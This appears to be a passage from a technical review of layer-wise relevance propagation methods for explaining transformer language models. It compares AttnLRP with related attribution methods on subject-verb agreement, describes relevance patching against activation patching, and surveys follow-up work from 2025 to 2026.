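Achtibat and colleagues also used the relevances to find neurons worth changing. The small language model Phi-1.5 completes "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched off one relevant neuron associated with cold and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The two changes together altered the output, but amplifying a neuron that strongly would probably have some effect even if the attribution had been poor.

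### Different winners on different models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested decomposition-based methods on subject-verb agreement, using a dataset of about 29,000 natural sentences. A model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb, and the method explains the difference between the two forms' scores. The relevance should fall on the verb's subject.

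The table gives the proportion of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, the main competing method, also holds attention weights constant but does not trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to the tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.885 | 0.614 |
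| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on Llama, but it does worse than the simpler LRP on GPT-2, and the plain gradient does just as well on BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences between model families. The test also assumes that a model that gets the verb right relies on the subject, which may not be true for every sentence.

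The same paper proves that AttnLRP is gradient × input on a modified network. For example, to split relevance equally between the two factors of a product, one writes ab as ½ab + ½ab and stops the gradient in the second half. The output stays the same, and gradient × input gives the relevances without using a root point. This method ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### Relevance patching

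Researchers often study the internal mechanisms of language models with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measure how the output changes. They have to repeat this for every component. Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate all the changes at once, multiplying each activation's change by its gradient at the first prompt.

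*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this product with the coefficient by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Like Ali and colleagues, it holds attention weights and standard deviations constant. For other products, it divides relevance equally between the factors. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Relevance patching generally correlated better than attribution patching with the true effects of activation patching in a test on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the park. John gave a book to" with the right name, and the test used 100 pairs of prompts. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956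 with relevance patching.

I find this test more convincing than most heatmap tests because activation patching measures what each component does to the output, so the estimate can be checked against that measurement. But Taylor's theorem does not explain LRP's success. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduce LRP through an expansion at a reference point that they never specify. Attribution patching is the actual Taylor estimate here, and it fails, presumably because the two prompts are too far apart for the gradient to be reliable.

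### Work since mid-2025

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds custom rules for positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens in a transformer, and leaves the existing rules for attention unchanged. According to the paper, earlier methods lose some of the relevance because they ignore these encodings. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need for a separate implementation for every new architecture. Its algorithm, DynamicLRP, applies a rule at each elementary operation in the graph that the software already records for computing gradients.

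Much of the 2026 work uses relevance as a tool for other tasks. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons that matter for particular languages in multilingual models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules and cites deep Taylor decomposition as their usual derivation. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the equal split to the model's weights, so that their relevances can guide further training. However, its method passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, which had produced the enormous values on LLaMA 2.

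*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and uses the average absolute relevance as a proxy for the average squared gradient. These two averages can rank inputs differently, as in the investment example.

The choice between attention rules may matter less than the theory suggests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) examines transformers trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Its main method is LRP, selected after deletion-style tests. Replacing AttnLRP with constant attention weights in one of these models hardly changed the gene rankings. Their correlation was 0.999 when the relevances came from the same cells and 0.946 when they came from all cells.
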